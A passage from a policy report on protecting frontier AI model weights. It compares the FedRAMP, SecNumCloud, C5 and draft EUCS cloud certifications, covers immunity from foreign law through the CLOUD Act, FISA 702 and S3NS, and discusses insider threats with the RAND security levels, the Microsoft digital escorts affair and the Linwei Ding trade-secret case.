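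The rules also require providers to operate at the "state of the art". ANSSI defines this as publicly accessible good practice and whatever follows obviously from it. RAND's OC5 attackers have expertise years ahead of public knowledge, so a provider can comply fully without considering the techniques that make those attackers dangerous.

SecNumCloud qualification takes four steps. The provider applies, the parties agree on an evaluation strategy, an evaluation centre approved by ANSSI carries out the evaluation, and ANSSI makes its decision. Qualification lasts at most three years, and ANSSI follows up during that time. The rules provide for an initial security review, continuing reviews and another after major changes. They also draw on PASSI, ANSSI's separate qualification for security audit firms. A public authority is therefore responsible for both the decision and the standard of the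 auditors, which is more than C5 offers.

A provider seeking SecNumCloud qualification chooses which activities to submit, from infrastructure, containers, platforms and software, and must meet every requirement for those it picks. Recommendations are optional, and ANSSI does not check them. A provider can sell other services, such as software development, alongside a qualified one without losing the qualification, but it cannot claim the qualification for them. ANSSI publishes a list of qualified services.

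SecNumCloud covers customers' data regardless of who the customer is, so unlike FedRAMP, it covers a private developer's weights. But ANSSI excludes users whose access the customer manages. On rented infrastructure, that would normally exclude the researchers who can read the weights. The assessment covers the provider's administrators but not the developer's.

SecNumCloud also provides weaker assurance about those administrators than its reputation might suggest. ANSSI states that the scheme gives no strong technical guarantees against the provider accessing data processed on the service, only contractual commitments. Customers who want technical protection must add encryption that they control. ANSSI also notes that virtualization separates customers from one another less effectively than physical separation does.

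A contract lets the developer sue if it is broken, but does little to stop a technician who has already decided to break it. A developer that chose SecNumCloud to keep weights away from cloud staff would therefore rely mainly on measures it adds itself.

### C5

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which introduced C5 in 2016, writes the criteria and leaves the audits to accounting firms. The BSI's president explains in *Kriterienkatalog Cloud Computing C5:2020* (2020) that the office sets objectives and lets providers decide how to meet them, because specific measures are hard to standardize across different clouds. A national authority could also hardly audit global services alone. The BSI takes no part in the audit or the report, and the auditor works for the provider, not its customers.

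Two editions of C5 are in use in December 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security published Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5):2026* (2026), the BSI published C5:2026 on 7 April, with 168 criteria in 17 areas, and it applies to audits starting on or after 1 June 2027. The audit firm KPMG counts 121 criteria in the 2020 edition and notes that providers may adopt the new one early. A developer that receives a C5 report this winter should check which edition the auditor used.

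C5's basic criteria describe the minimum for information with normal protection needs. For anything more sensitive, the BSI offers additional criteria as a starting point, and customers must judge whether these are enough. Providers can choose whether to include the additional criteria in their audit, and KPMG reports that this remains voluntary in the 2026 edition. It is hard to argue that frontier weights have normal protection needs, so a report on the basic criteria alone is weak evidence that a service is fit to hold them.

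C5 has two kinds of audit report. For a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the provider had suitable controls in place on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether those controls worked throughout a period. The BSI considers only Type 2 meaningful enough but accepts Type 1 for a service's first audit, as long as it isn't used several times in a row. According to heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more*, Germany's digital health system requires Type 2.

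The BSI also says that auditors who supervise and review the work should have three years' experience of IT audits or hold one of several professional certificates. That is a reasonable standard for checking whether a provider removes former employees' accounts on time, but it gives little assurance that an auditor would notice a weakness that only a state would exploit.

A C5 report describes the auditor's tests and the deviations found. A deviation need not lead to a negative opinion if other controls compensate for it. A provider that says only that it "has C5" may therefore be leaving out deviations that matter for weights, so developers need to read the report itself.

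Two of the BSI's reporting rules matter more for weights than for ordinary business data. The first lets a provider choose the "carve-out" method for subcontractors, under which the auditor examines how the provider monitors a subcontractor but not the subcontractor's own controls. The BSI generally treats a data center run by another company as a subcontractor, so a cloud can have a clean C5 report even though its auditor never tested the physical security of the building that houses the accelerators. The building's operator may have its own report, which the developer would then need to obtain.

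The other rule requires a Type 2 report to describe significant past incidents, including unauthorized access to customers' stored data. But the BSI typically considers an incident significant when it affected several customers and the provider informed them or the public. The theft of a single developer's weights affects one customer, so the provider could leave it out of the report, and the next AI company considering that cloud might not learn of it from C5.

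The catalogue limits the audit to components for which the provider is responsible. The BSI also lists "corresponding criteria" for customers, which show where they need controls of their own, such as updating the operating systems on rented machines. The auditor checks whether the provider has described these duties properly, not whether a particular developer performs them. The audit therefore excludes the developer's code and staff, but it covers rented accelerators if they belong to the service named in the report.

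C5:2026 adds criteria on confidential computing, customer separation and several other subjects that matter for protecting weights. Digital Policy Alert and KPMG do not list AI models among the new topics.

### EUCS

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, drafted EUCS under the Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which allows three assurance levels and describes the threat each should address. The basic level covers known basic risks, the substantial level adds attacks by people with limited skills and resources, and the high level covers state-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources.

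Higher levels require more testing. At Basic, the Act requires at least a review of technical documents. At Substantial, assessors look for publicly known vulnerabilities and test whether the security functions work correctly. High adds penetration tests to see how well the service resists skilled attackers. ENISA's 2020 public draft proposed renewable three-year certificates.

On paper, EUCS High is the closest of anything in the four schemes to RAND's approach, but it does not specify how capable the attacker is. "Significant skills and resources" could describe a criminal group at OC3 or a state team at OC4. No penetration tester will match the time and money behind an OC4 operation. An EUCS High certificate would be, at most, some evidence of resistance to OC3, and whether it was also evidence of resistance to OC4 would depend on the testers.

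According to Digital Policy Alert, ENISA derived the draft EUCS's Substantial level from Germany's C5:2020, and the BSI then added that level's requirements to C5:2026. C5:2026 is therefore aligned with a level intended for attackers of limited means, which suggests OC2 on RAND's scale. This fits the BSI's description of its basic criteria as meant for normal protection needs.

C5:2020 incorporated requirements from SecNumCloud 3.1. With this much overlap between the European schemes, a provider that holds two of their certificates has passed two assessments that partly cover the same requirements. The second assessor may catch a fault that the first missed, but a second certificate does little to widen the range of attackers the service has been checked against.

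No provider can hold an EUCS certificate yet. Member states still disagreed about sovereignty requirements in June 2024, so the European Commission withdrew the scheme from the agenda of the expert meeting that was due to approve it, according to Agence Europe's *Adoption of European Cyber Certification Scheme postponed once again*. Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification framework* (2026) found the final draft still pending in February 2026. By then the Commission had proposed a new Cybersecurity Act that would limit certification schemes to technical risks and keep them voluntary unless another law made them compulsory. The EU has been slow with other schemes too, formally adopting only one since 2019, according to Digital Watch's *EU revises Cybersecurity Act to streamline certification*. That scheme is based on the Common Criteria,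 an older method for evaluating security products.

The delay also matters for the French and German schemes, because national schemes with the same scope should normally lapse once EUCS takes effect. A rule that named SecNumCloud or C5 today might need rewriting in a few years, much as a rule that names "FedRAMP High" does now.

### The copies outside every certificate

An AI developer can bring more of its own systems under assessment by applying as a provider. Under SecNumCloud, a company that sells its model as finished software is responsible for the service's technical side, from the application down to the machines. Under C5, an auditor would examine the developer's staff and procedures, although the developer could exclude the underlying cloud company from the audit.

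All four schemes certify services that customers use. For a model developer, that would be the inference service. Training runs, experiments on unreleased models and backups in a research cluster are not part of that service, and the developer has no obvious reason to submit them for certification. RAND warned that one forgotten copy of the weights can undo excellent security elsewhere, but these schemes would not usually lead an assessor to look for one.

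The table compares the schemes as they stood in December 2026, for a developer that rents infrastructure from a provider.

| | FedRAMP | SecNumCloud 3.2 | C5 | EUCS (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacker** | None named; the older baselines follow the harm a loss would do | Those behind "the most common" cyberattacks | None named; basic criteria suit normal protection needs | Depends on level; High covers "significant skills and resources" |
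| **Object certified** | A cloud service, so far as it handles or affects federal data | A cloud service within the activities the provider submits | The cloud service described in the report | A cloud service |
| **Source of controls** | NIST SP 800-53 for Rev5; Key Security Indicators for 20x | ISO 27001 structure with ANSSI's additions | ISO 27001 and other standards; EUCS Substantial from the 2026 edition | C5:2020, for the Substantial level |
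| **Assessor and decision** | Recognized independent firm; FedRAMP certifies and each agency accepts its own risk | Approved evaluation centre; ANSSI decides | Accounting firm gives an opinion; customers judge it | Not final |
| **Testing** | Inspection and tests of the running service | Evaluation under an agreed strategy, plus security reviews | Design of controls (Type 1) or their operation over a period (Type 2) | From document review at Basic to penetration tests at High |
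| **Surveillance** | Quarterly reports and notices of changes, sent to agencies | Follow-up by ANSSI; reviews after major changes | New audits, which customers should ask for | Not final |
| **Validity** | No fixed term; depends on continuing duties | Three years at most | The date or period audited | Three years in the 2020 draft |
| **Developer's code and staff** | Outside | Outside | Outside; the report lists duties for customers | Probably outside |
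| **Rented accelerators** | Inside only if assessed for federal use | Inside if part of the qualified service | Inside if part of the audited service | Probably the same as C5 |
| **Model weights named** | No | No | Not in 2020, nor among the main additions of 2026 | No |

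## Foreign ownership and foreign legal orders

A cloud provider can meet every technical requirement in its certificate and still hand over a customer's files on the orders of a foreign court or intelligence agency. Sovereign schemes try to prevent this through legal immunity, which means restricting who owns a service and where it is located so that orders under foreign law cannot compel access to the data. Of the four schemes, only SecNumCloud requires immunity for certification.

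Vincent Strubel, who heads ANSSI, treats security and immunity from foreign law as separate problems. Testifying under oath at a hearing recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 35* (2026), he described digital sovereignty as resisting cyberattacks, living under one's own law and being free to choose critical technologies. He placed foreign legal orders under the second of these. He also argued that no purely technical measure can counter them and that encryption does not protect against the CLOUD Act, although that depends on who holds the keys.

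### What American law allows

The CLOUD Act of 2018 arose from Microsoft's refusal to give American investigators emails it stored in Ireland. Congress amended the existing law on stored data so that a provider under American jurisdiction must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if the servers are in another country. An American parent company usually controls its European subsidiary, so moving files to the subsidiary's data center in Paris does not protect them from American demands for data.

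The US CLOUD Act extended the geographical reach of existing orders but created no new grounds for issuing them. Investigators normally need a warrant to get the contents of an account, and a judge must find probable cause that the account contains evidence of a crime. An agency that merely wanted to study a French company's model would have trouble getting a warrant. Prosecutors who suspected the company of stealing trade secrets from an American rival might succeed, because the model's weights could be evidence.

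Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) is closer to what a government would use if it wanted the weights for their own sake. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), it lets intelligence agencies require American communications and cloud providers to hand over the calls, emails and internet communications of non-Americans whom the agencies believe to be abroad. A special court approves the scope of collection once a year. FISA counts companies as persons, so a European developer could in principle be a target, while an American developer could not lawfully be one. But Congress wrote section 702 with communications in mind, and it is less clear whether the law covers a file of weights in rented storage.

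Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continues under the court's existing approval. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that this approval runs until 17 March 2027. Much of the argument over renewal concerns whether agencies should need a warrant to search the collected material for Americans' communications, a reform that would not help a European AI company.

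### What SecNumCloud requires

ANSSI addresses foreign ownership and foreign legal orders in section 19.6 of the SecNumCloud rules, supported by section 19.2 on data location. The provider must have its registered office, central administration and main establishment in an EU member state, so a company registered in Dublin but run from California would not qualify.

ANSSI also limits who may own the provider. No single entity based outside the EU may hold more than 24% of the capital or voting rights, directly or indirectly, and all such entities together may hold no more than 39%. They may not have a veto under a contract or the company's statutes, or the right to appoint a majority of its managers or directors. These limits make it hard for an American court to find that an American shareholder controls the data. The limits apply to shareholders from every country outside the EU, including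 Britain and Switzerland. Strubel cited China's intelligence law as a concern alongside the American laws.

The provider must store and process customers' data in the EU, along with technical data such as logs, administrators' identities and access settings, which contain no weights but could help a thief. It must also administer and supervise the service from the EU. Customer support may operate from elsewhere if the provider lists what support staff can do and controls their access from the EU. A developer should therefore read that list before assuming that nobody outside the EU can access its systems.

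SecNumCloud's rules are stricter in one respect for foreign suppliers than for the provider itself. If the provider uses the services of a company that is based outside the EU, or is controlled by one that is, that supplier must have no technical means of obtaining customers' data. For the provider's own access, SecNumCloud relies mainly on a contractual promise, so the provider's engineers may be technically able to obtain the data.

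Section 19.6 also requires operational autonomy, meaning that the provider must be able to keep the service running with its own skills or with services available from at least two other companies. Otherwise, the foreign supplier must hold a SecNumCloud qualification. This requirement guards against a supplier switching the service off, for example because its government has imposed export controls. It protects a developer's ability to serve its model but does little to stop anyone from copying the weights.

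Two less precise provisions say that the service must respect fundamental rights and the EU's values, and that the assessment may consider the provider's links with a foreign government. The provider has one month to formally tell customers about any legal, organizational or technical change that could affect its compliance. A thief can copy a few terabytes of weights in much less time, so a developer could ask for advance notice in its contract.

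Section 19.6 does not forbid a European provider from doing business in the United States. A provider with offices or a subsidiary there might have to answer directly to an American court, regardless of who owns it. ANSSI partly addresses this by requiring the provider to assess the risk that non-EU law will apply to customers' data and to give customers the assessment on request. For protecting weights, this assessment may be more useful than the shareholding figures.

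### The dispute over EUCS

France wanted similar rules in the European scheme. Drafts that circulated in 2023 split the High level in two. The upper tier, usually called High+, would have required providers to have their headquarters in the EU and to show that their services were immune from foreign law. Member states including the Netherlands, Sweden and Ireland resisted. A draft in spring 2024 dropped the immunity rules.

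CNIL, France's data protection authority, objected in *Cloud* (2024) that EUCS no longer let providers demonstrate immunity from foreign law, even as an option at the highest level. It accepted that the risk of foreign disclosure is generally limited, particularly for non-sensitive data, but wanted stronger protection for large health databases, criminal records and data about minors. Without an immunity level, it argued, organizations could not rely on EUCS when choosing a cloud for their most sensitive projects. CNIL also thought that immunity criteria would stimulate the European cloud services that AI needs, noting that American providers had benefited from public contracts at home through FedRAMP.

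This industrial argument makes opponents suspicious. ITIF (2025), an American technology think tank, argues that SecNumCloud's limits on ownership, data storage and staff location make it practically impossible for most foreign firms to qualify. In its view, the rules favour French companies and create a closed market in the name of trust. It adds that they would force American firms to duplicate infrastructure and lose the efficiencies of a global network.

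The ownership limits exclude American providers, as ITIF says, but they can also serve a security purpose, because an American parent company can be ordered to hand over data held in Europe. The cost argument matters more for weights. Strubel told the inquiry that European services would probably cost more and that replacing a foreign supplier rarely preserves performance. If requiring immunity from foreign law leaves a developer with only a few small providers, the developer may escape foreign orders by moving its weights to a company with less experience defending against hackers.

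The Commission's January 2026 proposal for a new Cybersecurity Act would confine certification to technical risks, which appears to favour the opponents. Strubel, however, told the inquiry that the proposal reopens the debate on non-technical risks because it adds a separate mechanism for dealing with them.

The Commission also covers ownership and control in another proposed law, the Cloud and AI Development Act, which it published on 3 June to address Europe's shortage of computing capacity and its dependence on foreign providers. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing updated on 18 November, describes the proposal as still in the legislative process. The proposed sovereignty framework has four "Union assurance levels", which governments and EU bodies would use when buying cloud services. A private developer could presumably use the levels as a guide,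 but the purchasing rules would not cover its weights.

Responses to the EU Cloud and AI Development Act differ sharply. Connect Europe (2026), a telecoms association, welcomes common European criteria but wants them to be proportionate. Peters (2026), writing for the technology industry association CCIA, calls the Act discriminatory and warns that it risks severe market fragmentation. Tech Times (2026) reports that no American provider could legally meet the framework because of the CLOUD Act.

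By contrast, Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion, 2026) concludes that the law would probably preserve the status quo. It argues that a legal threshold tied to "the preservation of public order" leaves out too much public-sector work. Both predictions could come true if the strictest levels exclude American companies but apply to very few contracts.

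Under France's Decree 2026-272, which took effect on 17 April, private cloud providers that hold particularly sensitive data for state bodies must have a qualification or an equivalent European certificate that includes protection from foreign authorities, according to Digital Policy Alert's *France* (2026). A project already under way with a non-compliant provider can get a renewable one-year exemption until a compliant French service is available, and then up to 18 months' grace. *La norme de sécurité SecNumCloud 3.2 devient obligatoire* (Boero, 2026) reports that a prime ministerial order in August made SecNumCloud 3.2 the mandatory standard for this data.

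The French duty applies to the state's data, so a private AI company can still store its weights wherever it likes. As CNIL describes it, the law behind the decree requires protection against access by foreign authorities that EU or member-state law does not authorize, which is narrower than the word "immunity" suggests. An American prosecutor can still request the data through a legal assistance treaty, and French authorities then decide whether to obtain it.

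### S3NS and Google's technology

The French company S3NS is the best available test of whether foreign technology can meet these rules. The French defence and technology group Thales owns a majority of it, and ITPro's *Google backs Thales' public cloud services firm* reported plans to run Google's cloud services in three French data centers. On 17 December 2025, ANSSI qualified S3NS's infrastructure, platform and container services for three years. ANSSI's *Décision de qualification d’un service* (2025) also attests that the service offers protection from non-European law.

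Google could not have obtained SecNumCloud qualification for a cloud that it ran itself. It can take part as a supplier if it has no technical means of reaching customers' data and S3NS can operate without it. Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification* describes running a Google Cloud region autonomously as a world first. Only Google makes its cloud software, so S3NS can hardly rely on finding two other suppliers. S3NS's autonomy must therefore depend mainly on what its own engineers can do.

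That autonomy has limits. Strubel says that SecNumCloud gives a solid guarantee against a foreign government shutting down a particular service, but that nobody has an answer to a general cut-off from American or Chinese technology. If Europe stopped receiving updates, he expects the situation would quickly become untenable. Cloud services marketed as purely European share this problem with S3NS, because they also contain American components.

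Updates could also be used for theft, because S3NS runs software written by Google on machines that hold readable data while computing. If someone hid a harmful function in an update, S3NS would have to find it in a very large body of code. ANSSI's decision cites the evaluation reports but gives only their conclusion, so a developer cannot judge from it how well S3NS would do this. The qualification is good evidence that a customer's files are protected from an order requiring Google to retrieve them through normal access, which Google should not have, but weaker evidence that they are protected from a hidden change to the software.

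Strubel contrasts the cloud with 5G mobile networks. Because a 5G supplier has to work directly on the network, ANSSI concluded that France had to exclude some suppliers. In the cloud, a trusted European company can operate the foreign technology. A large AI cluster might fall between the two. If the operator needs the chip maker's engineers to diagnose faults in new accelerators, keeping them away from machines that hold weights will be harder.

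S3NS is also attracting foreign software companies. LeMagIT's *Cloud de confiance : ServiceNow rejoint SAP et OpenText sur S3NS* (2026) reports that Thales will operate ServiceNow's product on its qualified infrastructure. An American AI developer could try the same arrangement, but it would have to give Thales a working copy of its weights and trust Thales's staff as well as its own. That is a large risk to take for protection from the US government, which can still issue orders to the developer at home.

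### What immunity does for model weights

If a French developer and an American developer both rent accelerators from a SecNumCloud provider, the protection each gets from section 19.6 depends on who is trying to obtain the weights and how.

| Route to the weights | French developer | American developer |
|---|---|---|
| American order to the cloud provider | Strong protection, unless the provider has its own ties to the US | Strong protection, but of little value |
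| American order to the developer | No protection, though US courts may lack jurisdiction | No protection |
| French order to the provider or developer | No protection | No protection |
| Covert hacking by a state | Only indirect protection, through limits on suppliers' access | The same |
| Bribery of a technician | Very little protection | The same |

Immunity is most useful to the French developer, because an American intelligence agency could no longer get its model's weights by sending a secret order to an American cloud company. Such an order would be especially hard to detect. The provider's own staff would copy the weights using their normal access, so monitoring designed to catch intruders might miss it.

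The agency could still turn to hacking or bribery. Covert operations cost more than legal orders, can fail, and cause diplomatic trouble if the target discovers them, so closing the legal route should deter some attempts. It would probably not deter an operation at OC4 or OC5. The states that most worry American developers, such as China, already cannot serve enforceable orders on an American or French cloud company, so section 19.6 adds little protection against them.

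Section 19.6 restricts the provider and its suppliers, but not the customer. The American developer's researchers can therefore copy their weights from France to California whenever they like. An American court can also order the company to do so, because the company remains under American jurisdiction even when it uses a foreign cloud. The developer probably also keeps other copies in the United States.

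Hosting the weights in France also exposes them to the French state, so RAND's warning about intelligence services operating in their own countries applies. RAND does not name France, and French courts can restrain the country's agencies. Still, a developer has to consider the French government's conduct as well as the foreign orders it avoids by hosting there, and SecNumCloud assessors will not evaluate that government. A developer that keeps everything in the United States has to consider the US government's conduct in the same way.

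Defenders of ownership rules can reply that formal orders are only part of the problem. A foreign parent company can replace a subsidiary's managers, ask for technical documents or put its own people in sensitive posts, and its government may be able to influence it without going to court. Strubel similarly argues that France should look at the levers foreign states hold, whatever their present intentions, because technology choices can last 20 or 30 years and alliances may change in that time. The ban on vetoes and board majorities removes some of these levers.

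The reply is most convincing for suppliers. Strubel reports that the attacks ANSSI handles increasingly come through suppliers such as maintenance companies, outsourcing firms and cloud providers. If Google has no technical means of reaching data at S3NS, a spy who has broken into Google should not be able to reach it through Google either. A rule written to block legal orders therefore also protects against this kind of covert theft, and would be worth copying in a standard for weights even if the supplier and the developer came from the same country.

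It is less convincing for staff. Owners can put pressure on employees, but so can anyone who can bribe or threaten them. Section 19.6 limits who may own and direct the provider but does not require any check on the people who run its machines.

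## Insiders at the cloud provider and at the developer

The cloud provider's administrators and the developer's researchers and engineers can both reach model weights in a rented cloud, but a certificate mostly covers only the administrators. The researchers often have the easier route because their job already gives them access to the files, so they don't need to steal a password.

### Administrators under SecNumCloud

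SecNumCloud's personnel chapter, unlike its ownership rules, requires the provider to verify information about everyone involved in running the service, within the limits of the law and in proportion to the sensitivity of customers' data. The checks must be stricter for people with high administrative privileges, which ANSSI defines as the ability to gain further privileges, to act without leaving technical traces, or to disable or alter those traces. This definition suits model weights well because it covers people who could copy a model and hide the evidence.

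The provider must check that nothing in these administrators' past is incompatible with the job, but ANSSI does not specify which checks to run or how often to repeat them. A provider could comply by checking an administrator's background once, at hiring, and would not have to check again if that person ran into serious debt five years later.

Everyone involved in the service also signs an ethics charter, promising loyalty and discretion. The most privileged administrators accept a further clause on trade secrets in their employment contracts. A customer can ask to see the charter and the penalties for breaking the provider's security policy.

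The rules on access are more concrete. Administrators under the provider's responsibility must have accounts in their own names, and the provider must be able to list everyone who can reach a given machine. It must review access rights every year, or every quarter for shared technical accounts, and keep a list of combinations of rights that no one person may hold. Administrators must log in with strong multi-factor authentication, from terminals used only for administration. Most of these measures make it harder for an outsider to pose as an administrator, but do much less to stop a real administrator from stealing weights.

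A provider's support engineer may look at a customer's data only with the customer's explicit consent and after passing the stricter background check. If the engineer works remotely from outside the EU, a second vetted person must watch through a secured gateway and be able to question or block each action. ANSSI also lets someone who has not passed the stricter check maintain the infrastructure remotely, if a vetted person supervises in the same way. In both cases the provider logs what happened and withdraws access afterwards.

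On site, a vetted member of staff must also supervise any outside visitor who diagnoses, maintains or administers equipment. This resembles a two-person rule, but an administrator who works for the provider in France can act alone. ANSSI also sets no limit on how many administrators a provider may have.

### Administrators under FedRAMP

FedRAMP's High control list, which still applies to Class D under Rev5, covers many of the same measures. Providers must screen staff before giving them access, divide sensitive duties among several people, grant no more privileges than a job needs, and log the use of those privileges. They must also train staff to recognize insider threats.

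FedRAMP's 2023 edition tied repeat screening to federal schedules. People in high-impact positions of public trust needed a new investigation in the fifth year, while those in low-risk positions never needed one. FedRAMP has since withdrawn most of the values it had set within controls, so providers can probably now choose their own intervals.

FedRAMP's High list omits two controls in the NIST catalogue that deal with insiders more directly. AC-3(2), dual authorization, requires two authorized people to approve a privileged command before the system carries it out. The SL5 Standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, reprints NIST's recommendation to rotate these people so that two of them have less chance to conspire. PM-12 requires an insider threat program, which combines technical logs with other information, such as personnel records, to identify employees who may pose a risk.

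FedRAMP omits dual authorization because NIST does not select it for its Low, Moderate or High baseline, so an organization has to add it deliberately. It omits PM-12, the insider threat program control, because NIST keeps all program management controls out of those baselines. NIST does this because the controls apply to a whole organization rather than to one system, so the omission does not show that FedRAMP judged insider programs unimportant. A large provider may well have both protections, but a developer cannot infer this from the certificate.

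### The digital escorts

In July 2025 the news organization ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. The engineers passed instructions to Americans with security clearances, known as digital escorts, who entered the commands. According to ProPublica, the escorts often had far less technical skill than the engineers they supervised, and one escort said they could not tell whether the work was malicious. Microsoft replied that its staff abroad had no direct access to customers' data and that it had disclosed the practice to the government.

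Within days, Microsoft stopped using engineers in China to support the department's cloud, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a review. In August Hegseth announced that the practice had ended, sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern and called for an outside audit. By then ProPublica had found similar arrangements for other federal agencies, and Microsoft promised to change those too. ProPublica did not identify any theft through an escort, so the case is evidence of a weak control but not of a successful attack.

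The relevant FedRAMP control was stricter than the provider's practice. MA-5, which covers maintenance personnel, requires anyone supervising a worker who lacks the necessary authorization to be technically competent to do so. It is in both the Moderate and High FedRAMP baselines, and the Defense Department builds its own cloud requirements on FedRAMP's. Apparently the provider applied the rule poorly and nobody checked closely enough. An assessor can confirm from a file that an escort holds a clearance, but would have to test the escort with a harmful command to find out whether the escort would notice it.

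The control also treated an unauthorized engineer in Ohio the same as one in China, where the law can oblige people to help the intelligence services. ProPublica later reported that a security plan Microsoft had given the department mentioned escorted access but not engineers in China. An official who read the plan would have had little reason to ask about them.

SecNumCloud permits a similar arrangement. ANSSI is stricter about support work that involves customers' data, and requires both the engineer abroad and the supervisor to pass the enhanced background check. But its rules on remote work cover only what the supervisor can do, such as block an action or ask for an explanation, and not how much the supervisor must know. SecNumCloud also bans foreign suppliers from having the technical means to obtain customers' data, which gives better protection because it does not rely on the supervisor's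 judgement.

A supervisor would find weights even harder to protect than office documents, because new accelerators fail in unfamiliar ways and the few people who can diagnose the faults may work for the chip maker. A developer whose provider uses escorts should ask what share of commands the escorts have refused. If they have never refused one, they are probably typing whatever they are given.

### Researchers who need the weights

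ANSSI excludes users whose access the developer manages itself. If a researcher's account is instead in the provider's own identity system, SecNumCloud's chapter on access requires the provider to offer tools for separating roles and reviewing access rights. But the developer decides how to use those tools, and could give every researcher permission to download the weights without affecting the provider's certificate.

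RAND's SL3 benchmark is aimed largely at this gap. It bars even authorized staff from reading the weights directly, because anyone who can read the files can easily copy them. Researchers instead work through software with a few narrow functions. In fine-tuning, for example, one function could run the model on a researcher's inputs and return the last layer's outputs, and another could carry error signals back through the model, without the researcher ever receiving the weights. The security team has to certify each function, since one that looks harmless can still leak the weights through repeated use.

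Some work needs freer access to the weights, so RAND caps the number of people who may have it. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights, on a system that limits how much data comes out. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly, on an isolated network in a room where nobody can bring in or take out storage devices. Only 20 may make copies, and several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve each full copy.

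A rough calculation shows why the caps matter. If each person with access had a one in 1,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one thief would be about 63 percent among 1,000 people, 10 percent among 100 and 2 percent among 20. If a theft needed two people, the chance that a group of 20 included two thieves in the same year would be only about 0.02 percent. These results assume that each person decides independently, but an intelligence service would try to recruit or place both people, which is one reason RAND demands more at SL4.

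At SL3, at least two people must also approve changes to sensitive code, and nobody keeps access permanently. Security staff review sensitive actions before they take effect. The company checks every employee's background and extensively rescreens those with access to weights or other sensitive systems every six months. RAND also wants outside testers to start with an employee's credentials, so that a simulated attack shows what a dishonest employee could do.

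SL3 also bars third-party services from accessing the weights. Read strictly, this rule excludes an ordinary rented cloud, because the provider's administrators may be able to read the weights on the machines they run. A developer could comply only if the hardware prevented those administrators from reading the weights. RAND separately requires any supplier whose employees could access the weights to have security commensurate with the developer's own. A provider that screens its administrators only once, at hiring, would not meet this standard for a developer that screens its researchers twice a year.

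SL4 adds a program like the one the US government uses to judge the reliability of people who work with nuclear weapons. It applies to everyone with direct access to the weights and includes some monitoring of employees and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies. SL4 also requires a waiting period for changes to the code that controls access to the weights, which is at least 24 hours in RAND's example. The delay gives colleagues time to notice if someone has used several stolen accounts to propose and approve a change overnight.

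### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented insider theft from an AI company involved technical documents rather than weights. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) describes trial evidence that he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal Google cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. While at Google, he also negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

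The documents described the hardware and software, including chip designs, that Google's data centers use to train large models. Police arrested Ding in March 2024 on four counts of trade secret theft (Tucker, 2024, *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*). Prosecutors later expanded the case. At trial, the defence argued that the documents were not legally trade secrets and that prosecutors and Google were turning the company's employee rules into criminal law (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*).

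In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but upheld the theft convictions. Ding received a prison sentence of one day less than a year, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his company and four entities linked to a Chinese start-up investor.

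After the partial acquittal, Ding fits RAND's OC3 class, which includes insiders who act without a state behind them. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The case should worry other developers because Google has one of the most experienced security teams in the industry, yet a disorganized thief copied its documents for eleven months and kept them for most of another year.

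A cloud certificate probably would not have stopped Ding. Google sells certified cloud services, but the certificates cover the systems that serve customers, and Ding took Google's own internal documents. Controls like those the schemes require would also have had limited effect. Prosecutors say his plan began in 2022, when a Chinese company was courting him, so a background check in 2019 could not have revealed it. SecNumCloud requires providers to keep logs for at least six months, but a company that kept them only that long would have deleted the records of Ding's earliest uploads before he had finished copying.

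Screening repeated every six months would have taken place at least once during the copying, but it would have helped only if it had uncovered his secret negotiations. RAND's ban on direct read access would probably work better, since it does not depend on discovering an employee's intentions. The ban suits weights better than documents, because engineers have to read a chip design to work on it, while most users of a model never need to see its weights.

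RAND also recommends telling staff that the company will aggressively prosecute any tampering with sensitive files. Ding's sentence weakens that warning, although each theft count carried up to ten years and a court might punish the theft of a frontier model more severely. Someone who expects to earn millions from a stolen model may still risk a year in prison.

### Sensitivity levels in the SL5 Standard

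Thiergart and colleagues give every job at the developer one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of the weights. Everyone completes a long disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. At SenL-4 and SenL-5, the company also interviews the employee and the employee's references. Monitoring ranges from periodic criminal checks and account audits at the lowest level to close observation of how custodians use the most sensitive systems.

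Employees' duties also increase with each level. From SenL-3, they must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. These duties fit the Ding case closely, although an employee who is lying to the company would probably not report the contact. SenL-4 also requires employees to give notice of travel, and SenL-5 adds restrictions that continue after they leave.

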